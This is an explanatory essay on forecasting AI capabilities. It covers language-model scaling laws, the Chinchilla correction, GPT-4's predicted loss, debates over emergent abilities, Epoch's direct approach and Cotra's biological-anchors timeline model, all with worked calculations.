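A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a language model's error, called the loss, from the model's size, the amount of training data or the training compute. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of $\ln 7$, or about 1.95.

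Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law, which means that each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. If developers divide the compute well between model size and data,

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050},$$

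where $C$ is the training compute and $C_c$ is a constant. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.05}$, or 0.966. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, about a million times the compute. The returns are small but very regular, and the relationship held over eight orders of magnitude. The model's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This helps a forecaster, who doesn't have to guess the details of a future design as long as it is still a Transformer.

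Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use a tenfold increase in compute to make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. They favored size because a larger model learns more from each token, even though, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the loss in their formulas falls faster with more data than with more parameters. Developers mostly followed the advice. Over the next two years they built models with 137 billion to 530 billion parameters and trained each on at most about 300 billion tokens.

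### The correction of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that this advice was wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower this rate on a preset schedule. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run and taken some readings partway through, when the rate was still high, so short runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters. The trend bends slightly as models grow, so a line fitted to the smallest ones has a somewhat different slope.

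To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Although Kaplan's team had seen no sign of deviation across eight orders of magnitude, their rule had led developers to build models about four times too large for their compute.

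Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other two are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. For Chinchilla, $N$ is $7 \times 10^{10}$ and $D$ is $1.4 \times 10^{12}$, so

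$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.$$

For Gopher the same sum is $1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99$. Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by more. The two models' predicted losses differ by about 0.06, and their exam scores differed by seven points.

Later work changed the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again:

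| Part of the loss | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for finite size | $406.4 / N^{0.34}$ | $482.01 / N^{0.3478}$ |
| Penalty for finite data | $410.7 / D^{0.28}$ | $2085.43 / D^{0.3658}$ |

Hoffmann's team has confirmed that its fitting program stopped too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the fit worse. The original margins of error were so narrow that the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. The new constants give a predicted loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla. They also give an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Hoffmann's team used, instead of the 70 or so that the original constants give.

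The change from 1.94 to 1.97 is small, but the two sets of constants can give very different predictions for models unlike those already measured. Suppose a developer has only Gopher's 300 billion tokens and wants to match Chinchilla by building a larger model. With the published constants, no model is large enough, because the penalty for limited data alone keeps the loss above Chinchilla's. With the refitted constants, a model of 2.2 trillion parameters would match Chinchilla, using about seven times as much compute.

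### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict the results of a very expensive training run while it was under way. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts.

To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI's researchers trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured the loss on internal company code that they had kept out of the training data, then fitted a power law plus a constant for the loss that more compute cannot remove. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its early results. On their graph, GPT-4's final loss falls on the predicted curve. OpenAI calls the accuracy high but gives no figure for the error.

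The second forecast was about a practical task, writing code. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model passes one if the code it writes works. The researchers predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. They excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very close for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the published graph. It was almost as close for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

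The researchers had to leave out the hardest problems because they could use a problem only if every small model in the fit solved it at least once in many attempts. If a model never solves a problem, its estimated pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The forecast therefore covered only problems that much weaker models could already solve occasionally.

Other abilities were harder to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking when the outcome suggests the wrong answer. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The two forecasts also did not cover the results that drew most attention, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-3.5 had scored near the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 near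 the top tenth.

### Sudden jumps

By the time OpenAI published its forecast, many researchers thought that some useful abilities could not be predicted from small models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As compute increases, performance stays near the level of guessing over several orders of magnitude and then rises steeply. The paper lists examples with the compute at which each ability first appeared.

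| Ability | Model | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Answering MMLU questions better than chance | GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

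GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, the test in the last row, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the one-directional design and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design and beat chance with about eight times as much compute, so GPT-3 had failed because it was too small, not because of its design.

The thresholds also depend on method. Google's researchers found that teaching models to follow written instructions made them worse at new tasks if they had been trained with $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP or less, and better only at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Another group soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues warn that the thresholds they list are not fixed for each ability.

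Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps in models' abilities come from the way researchers score them. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. Marking only whole answers can therefore make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. When the three researchers scored addition digit by digit, they found steady improvement, as Quanta Magazine reported.

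This explains many jumps but probably not all of them. Wei's team had considered the idea and found that loss on six of their tasks improved while accuracy was still at chance. They pointed out that they couldn't predict from this when accuracy would start to rise, and that jumps also occur on tasks with no partial credit, where the model only picks from a list. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the idea on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct choice, which can rise by any amount. This score still began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

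When a jump happens can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure of error, their results on problems longer than those in training tended to fall into two clusters, one for models that had learned the general method and one for those that hadn't. For abilities like this, a forecaster can at best give the chance that a model of a given size will succeed.

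If small models make measurable progress on a task, such as getting more digits of a sum right, a forecaster can fit a curve to that progress and work out when whole answers will become reliable. If the measure stays flat until the loss reaches some threshold, small models' results don't show where that threshold is. Nobody has a general way to tell the two cases apart beforehand. Some researchers look for simpler tasks on which small models' results correlate with later success on the hard one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this work, concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

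### Predicting benchmark scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance followed a smooth, predictable curve as models scaled up on 18 of the tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

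The trend on the same task could also differ between laboratories. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell with scale in one group's models but followed a clean curve in another's, partly because the groups gave the models different numbers of answers to choose from. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one.

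In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues identified one reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 will choose it if each of the three wrong answers has less, but will miss it if one of them has 0.4. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers as well as how much it gives the right one.

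Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had much better results. The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to training compute $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

with separate constants $A$ and $\alpha$ for each benchmark and an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests. They fitted the curves to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were wrong by 2 percentage points on average. The worst case was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. Predicting the loss first and then converting it to a score gave errors about three times as large, because a small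 error in the first step grows in the second.

These results are consistent with the 39 percent. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks, used one training recipe and one data mixture, and fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their fits became unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. When they trained models on general web text alone, without the usual code and mathematics, scores on programming and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing. So the formula works for tasks that models have begun to learn from relevant training data.

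Other methods have lowered the error further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's accuracy later in training from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. The method still needs measurements from earlier in training.

Training data seems to be the main thing a forecaster has to hold fixed. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same text to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. But developers change their data all the time. Further training after pretraining can also shift benchmark scores substantially, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), and developers can let a finished model use more compute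 on each answer.

### The direct approach

Turing and Moravec asked how much hardware a machine needs to match a person, and predicting a benchmark score falls short of answering that. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI tried to answer it from scaling laws alone, without using brain comparisons or benchmarks. In their method, which they called the direct approach, a hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The longer the judge needs, the better the imitation.

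If a language model knew the true probability of every next token in human writing, its loss would equal the unavoidable part, $E$. The remaining loss, $L - E$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives to an ideal judge, one who knows both sets of probabilities. A judge who starts with even odds and stops at 90 percent confidence needs about 1.76 units of evidence on average. A human judge misses most of the clues, so the method divides the evidence by a slowdown factor $s$. The number of tokens a person needs is then

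$$k = \frac{1.76\,s}{L - E}.$$

With Hoffmann's published constants, Chinchilla's $L - E$ is about 0.25, so an ideal judge would recognise its writing after about 7 tokens. A person with a slowdown of 50, who needs 50 times as much text, would recognise it after around 360 tokens, or a paragraph or two.

To estimate the compute required, Barnett and Besiroglu had to choose how long a model must go undetected to count as able to do a person's work. For chess they suggested 250 moves, because few games last longer, and a player whom a grandmaster can't tell from another grandmaster over that many moves must play about as well as one. For work in general they averaged guesses from Epoch AI's staff, most of which fell between about 3,000 and 140,000 tokens, with a slowdown of 10 to 290. The middle values are roughly 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53. With these values, $L - E$ must fall to about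 0.0045, 1/55 of Chinchilla's.

According to Hoffmann's published formula, that takes about $10^{35}$ FLOP, or 200 million times what Grok 4 used. With the refitted constants it takes about $3 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, or 400 times less. The answer is sensitive to the constants because the last bit of loss takes so much compute to remove. Under the published constants, each tenfold reduction in $L - E$ takes about three million times as much compute. If $k$ and $s$ are independent, the ranges Barnett and Besiroglu gave for them spread the middle 70 percent of their distribution over about 14 orders of magnitude. They had criticised an earlier forecast based on biological anchors for spreading its estimates over more than 20.

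They presented the result as an upper bound on the compute needed with current methods. A model that nobody can tell from a competent person must be at least as competent, but a model can be competent without writing or playing like a person. AlphaGo, for example, won with moves that no professional would have chosen. Training a model to do a job should therefore take no more compute than training it to imitate human workers so closely that an expert can't tell the difference. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post that explains the approach, adds that developers needn't build such systems by copying human behaviour exactly.

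The logic is reasonable, but the number is an upper bound only if the scaling law holds for at least eight orders of magnitude beyond any model yet trained. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists further assumptions, including that a human judge updates in the same direction as an ideal judge but more slowly, and that the statistics of language are stable enough for a long sample to represent the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure how much more slowly humans update, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it.

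The value of $E$ is a more serious problem. In a scaling law, $E$ is the level at which one kind of model's loss seems to flatten out. The direct approach treats it as the true unpredictability of human writing, which could well be lower. The original and refitted values of $E$ differ by 0.13, nearly thirty times the gap the model is supposed to reach. If the true value is even 0.01 below the fitted one, no amount of compute would let a model of this kind pass the test.

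Epoch AI later combined the approach with trends in spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when such AI would arrive, but cautioned that the estimates were not its authors' overall view.

### How weak a system is enough

All of these predictions started from a system of the same kind as the predicted one, but far weaker. The table shows how far each prediction extrapolated beyond its evidence. The last column converts that distance into years, at the recent rate of one doubling of training compute every 5.2 months.

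| Prediction | Extrapolated by a factor of | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues: scores on twelve benchmarks | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues: best model size for Gopher's compute | About 190 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4's pass rate on most of HumanEval | At least 1,000 | 4.3 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 | 5.8 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu: writing that passes as human | About $4 \times 10^{13}$ | 20 |

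The first four have proved correct, and nobody has tested the last. A forecaster can therefore predict several years ahead without anything close to the finished system. Moravec could not do this in 1976 because he had no general vision program to measure. But the weak system has to show some sign of the ability. OpenAI's small models had to solve each programming problem at least once, and Apple's had to do slightly better than guessing.

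The years in the table also somewhat overstate how early someone could have made these predictions. OpenAI trained its small models with the same methods it developed for GPT-4. Someone with the same amount of compute four years earlier would have had to use older methods, and could have predicted only how a very large model built with those methods would perform.

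## 2020: a forecast from the compute needed to train a brain-sized model

The brain comparisons of 1988 to 2008 left out the computing needed for learning. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra started with an estimate of the brain's speed, used scaling laws to estimate the computing needed to train a model, and used that to forecast a date for transformative AI (TAI). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and circulated the report as a draft.

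Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra took this to mean raising economic growth roughly tenfold, from 3 percent a year to 30 percent. To forecast when it would arrive, she estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods ($R$), how fast better methods would reduce that amount ($K$), and how much compute someone would be able and willing to buy in each later year ($H$). Any hardware forecast depends on these three quantities, but few forecasters had put numbers on all of them.

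She estimated the training compute in six ways, each starting from a biological anchor, a quantity taken from brains or evolution.

### From the brain's speed to a model's size

Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had just finished a report on how much computation the brain does. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary of the debate, gives his range as $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith relied partly on experts' estimates and partly on counting synapses. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. At one FLOP per signal, the lowest of these values give $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, while $10^{15}$ synapses and one signal a second give $10^{15}$, which Cotra used as her central figure. Reaching $10^{17}$ takes about 100 FLOP per signal.

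Bostrom had done much the same multiplication in 1997 and got $2.5 \times 10^{17}$. Most of the difference comes from the firing rate, since he assumed 100 signals a second at every synapse.

An artificial system might compute more or less efficiently than a brain. A brief comparison by Paul Christiano found that human-made devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Cotra also compared AI systems with animals. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, does about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she thought the two were about equally sophisticated. Astral Codex Ten reasonably asked what a bee and a *StarCraft* program could be equally good at. Cotra ultimately used her judgment to set the model's running compute at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, ten times the brain's.

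She then estimated the number of parameters. Existing neural networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she thought a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, which gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, so the model has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

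### Why longer tasks cost more to learn

Three of the six anchors are for training a neural network of this size. They differ only in the effective horizon, Cotra's term for how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is about a second. A model learning to run a company might have to run one for years before it's clear whether its decisions were good.

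Cotra's formula for the training compute is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is the computation the model does per second, $H$ is the horizon in seconds and $P$ is the number of parameters. The last part, $K P^{\alpha}$, is the number of separate pieces of feedback the model needs. She took $\alpha$ to be about 0.8, largely from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, and one of her examples uses 1,700 for $K$. The seconds are "subjective", meaning that each is the amount of experience a person would have in one second, however fast the computer runs.

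Her medium horizon has a middle value of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. A model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters needs

$$1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{14}$$

pieces of feedback, about two per parameter. To get each one, the model has to work for 32,000 seconds at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, which takes $3.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The total is

$$3.2 \times 10^{20} \times 6.5 \times 10^{14} \approx 2 \times 10^{35} \text{ FLOP}.$$

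The median in the report is $3 \times 10^{34}$, about a seventh of this. The gap probably arises because Cotra used a computer to combine wide ranges of values, and the product of the middle values need not be the middle of the combined range. A factor of seven is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, which are uncertain by factors of a thousand.

A task with a horizon a thousand times as long takes a thousand times as much compute to learn, because the number of pieces of feedback depends on the model's size, while the compute for each one depends on how long the model has to run to get it. Cotra's short horizon runs from 1 second to 17 minutes, and the median estimate for that anchor is $10^{31}$ FLOP. Her long horizon runs from about 12 days to 32 years, with a median estimate of $10^{38}$ FLOP.

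She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and AlphaStar played 400,000 years of *StarCraft*. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and that researchers were unlikely to write such a learning method by hand, so they would have to train a model to be good at learning. Animals got this ability through natural selection, where each round of feedback took a generation lasting months or years, so training a model for it might also need feedback on that scale.

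But there are several ways to shorten the horizon. Instead of waiting years for the outcome, a teacher can approve of a good first step, as parents do when they make children brush their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's program for the game *Dota* learned to win matches of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

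The average horizon is hard to estimate when training mixes tasks of different lengths. Cotra considered a rule in which a fixed share of the training goes to tasks of one second, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent, a difference that multiplies the compute needed for training by about 150,000. Nobody in 2020 knew which share was right or whether the rule itself was correct.

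### A lifetime and a genome

The lowest anchor is the computation a person's brain does while the person grows up. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, 32 years (a billion seconds) comes to $10^{24}$ FLOP, only about ten times what AlphaStar's training took. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models learned from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime and babies are born with abilities that a new model lacks. She also noted that human-made things tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as natural ones, and thought training a model was more like manufacturing it than running it.

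That gave a median of $10^{27}$ FLOP. The range around it included amounts that companies could already afford, yet no company had trained a transformative model. So she ruled out anything below AlphaStar's $10^{23}$ FLOP and lowered the probability of amounts between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's range and raised its median to $10^{28}$.

The genome anchor uses the same running compute as the neural network anchors but far fewer parameters. Evolution found human brains by searching among genomes, a much smaller space than that of all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and if researchers could search a similarly small space, a model might need only that many parameters. Cotra combined this parameter count with a horizon of 1 to 32 years and got a median of $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP.

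She doubted that anyone could soon design such a model. It would have to perform more than ten million FLOP per parameter per second, and if researchers knew how to build models with so few parameters for that much computation, they would already be doing so to save money. She also tested the idea on a smaller problem, learning a new video game as quickly as a person does. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by this method a model the size of a mouse's brain should have cost two to three million dollars to train, but nobody had managed it. Astral Codex Ten added that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours. She kept the anchor mainly as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long tasks.

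### Rerunning evolution

The most expensive anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so Cotra used nematodes, a group of small worms. She assumed $10^{21}$ of them alive at any moment, each doing $10^4$ FLOP/s:

$$10^{16} \text{ s} \times 10^{21} \text{ animals} \times 10^4 \text{ FLOP/s} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}.$$

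Leaving out larger animals matters less than one might expect. The seven billion people alive in 2020, at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, performed about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP/s in total, slightly less than the worms' $10^{25}$. The human population has also been that large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had examined this approach in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates the compute it would require. He imagined a computer simulating $10^{25}$ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year. Depending on how much detail each neuron needs, this takes $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP in total. Cotra's figure is near the low end of this range.

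Shulman and Bostrom also raised a problem with treating any such figure as an upper limit. Intelligent observers always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if this happens on only one suitable planet in a trillion. We therefore can't use the history of life on Earth to rule out that evolution was extremely lucky here. If it was, one rerun would probably not produce intelligence.

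Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mistakenly gives the evolution anchor as $10^{45}$ FLOP. The original report and the site's 2022 summary of it both give $10^{41}$.

Cotra thought there was a 90 percent chance that $10^{41}$ FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. AlphaStar's training run used about as much computation as the worms in her estimate perform in a hundredth of a second, and it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. Engineers could also avoid some of evolution's waste. For instance, they could design tests that measure the desired ability much more cleanly than survival does, since an animal's survival depends heavily on luck.

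### The weights, and the effect of better methods

Cotra weighted each anchor by her probability that the compute required is about what the anchor predicts. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected tricks such as human feedback to shorten a horizon of months by a factor of a few hundred, but not a million. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10 percent allows for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. She assumed that in that case nobody would build transformative AI this century.

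The requirement also falls as methods improve.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Halves every | Median FLOP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | $10^{26}$ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Genome | 10% | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | $3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | $3 \times 10^{31}$ |
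| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | $10^{34}$ |
| Evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | $10^{36}$ |
| None of these | 10% | | | |

Cotra based her halving times mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody could measure progress towards a model that didn't exist, whereas thousands of researchers could work directly on a standard image test. She also capped the total improvement at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold, depending on the anchor.

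In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She expected many readers to change the numbers. This input is important because a thousandfold improvement in methods has the same effect as a thousandfold fall in the price of computing.

### What someone could afford

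The compute available for one training run is the number of FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars someone will spend. In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP. At that price, training the medium-horizon model would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars, more than three thousand years of the world's economic output.

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, it had recently been halving only every three or four years, but she expected new chips to restore the faster trend. She assumed the improvement would stop at $10^{24}$ FLOP per dollar.

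Spending had much more room to grow. AlphaStar's final training run had cost about $1 million. She expected the largest run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that. She based her ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which led her to conclude that a country might devote 1 percent of its output to AI for five years. If the final training run took a fifth of that money, it could cost up to 1 percent of one year's output in the largest economy. She assumed that economy would grow by 3 percent a year.

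The next table gives a simplified version of the calculation. The economy starts at $21 trillion in 2020, and each trend continues steadily until it reaches its limit. Cotra's curves flatten gradually, so they are somewhat lower in later years. The probabilities in the last column are from the report.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP available | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
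| 2031 | $2 \times 10^{18}$ | $8 billion | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 10% |
| 2052 | $7 \times 10^{20}$ | $540 billion | $4 \times 10^{32}$ | 50% |
| 2100 | $10^{24}$ | $2.2 trillion | $2 \times 10^{36}$ | Almost 80% |

By 2031, better methods have reduced the lifetime anchor's median to about $10^{27}$ FLOP, which the largest budget covers. That anchor can contribute at most 5 percentage points. Most of the rest of the 10 percent comes from the low-compute end of the short-horizon range.

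By 2052 the available compute exceeds the medians of four anchors, which have a combined weight of 65 percent. The chance that this compute is enough is lower than 65 percent because each anchor is a range covering many orders of magnitude, and parts of those four ranges are still above the available compute. The low ends of the long-horizon and evolution ranges raise the chance slightly. In 2100 the available compute just reaches even the evolution anchor's median. The chance can't pass 90 percent, because 10 percent of the weight is on the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough.

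### Why a huge range of costs gives a few decades of dates

The anchors' median compute estimates for 2020 range from $10^{28}$ to $10^{41}$ FLOP. An Astral Codex Ten post expressed unease that, despite this range, four of the six anchors gave dates within about twenty years of 2050, close to existing forecasts from surveys and prediction sites.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. From 2025 to about 2040, Cotra's budget doubles every 2 years, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and the medium-horizon requirement halves every 2 years. Together these trends halve the gap between the computing required and the computing the budget can buy every 8 or 9 months, so a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about 7 years. In the early 2040s the budget reaches its ceiling and the methods for this anchor stop improving. After that, only cheaper computing and economic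 growth narrow the gap, so the same error moves the date by more than 20 years and the dates are more spread out than before the slowdown.

The median is therefore quite sensitive to when the fast growth starts and stops. Cotra thought defensible inputs could put it anywhere from 2040 to 2080. Astral Codex Ten gave the genome anchor no weight and the others equal weight, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed slower economic growth, slower price falls and faster progress in methods. Some of these changes pulled the median earlier and others later, and together they moved it from 2052 to about 2065. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a forecasting tournament. Putting the participants' forecasts into Cotra's model moved the median much further, to about 2090. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while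 Cotra expected $1 billion in 2025.

### What the date was supposed to mean

Cotra calculated when the compute for one large training run would become affordable. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she treated that date as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. She said the real date could be later, because developers also need data, suitable training environments and time to make a system reliable, or earlier, because someone might find a cheaper way. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when there would be little time to prepare anything besides the computer, and to understate it late in the century.

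The estimate works better as a bound than as a description of how people will build AI, because there may be cheaper routes. If training a brain-sized network would work, then by the time someone can afford it, they will either do it or have found something cheaper. Cotra did not assume that the first transformative system would be a single giant network, and thought that many smaller systems working together might well come first. But the bound depends on the expensive route working, which became a main point of dispute between Yudkowsky and Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky the following year.

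She didn't treat 2052 as a strict upper bound, though. She thought the reasons for an earlier date and for a later one roughly cancelled out, and rounded her own median for transformative AI to 2050.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later she made that median ten years earlier. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. In 2020 she had given a 15 percent chance by 2036. She had since lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, and thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. AI had also progressed faster than she expected.

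None of these reasons involves a new measurement of the brain. The change in horizon affects the calculation most, since moving from the medium anchor to the short one cuts the 2020 requirement by a factor of 3,000.

The ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, about 20 training tokens per parameter, would raise the requirement. A model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters would need $6 \times 10^{15}$ tokens, nine times as many pieces of feedback as in the calculation above. But a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that the same result could move the forecast earlier. A brain can't double its training data without a longer life or faster senses, so evolution may have made it larger than it would need to be if data were plentiful. An artificial model with plenty of data might then match a person while being much smaller than a brain. Another reader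 replied that a larger network also learns faster from each new example, and that this ability is much of what people mean by intelligence.

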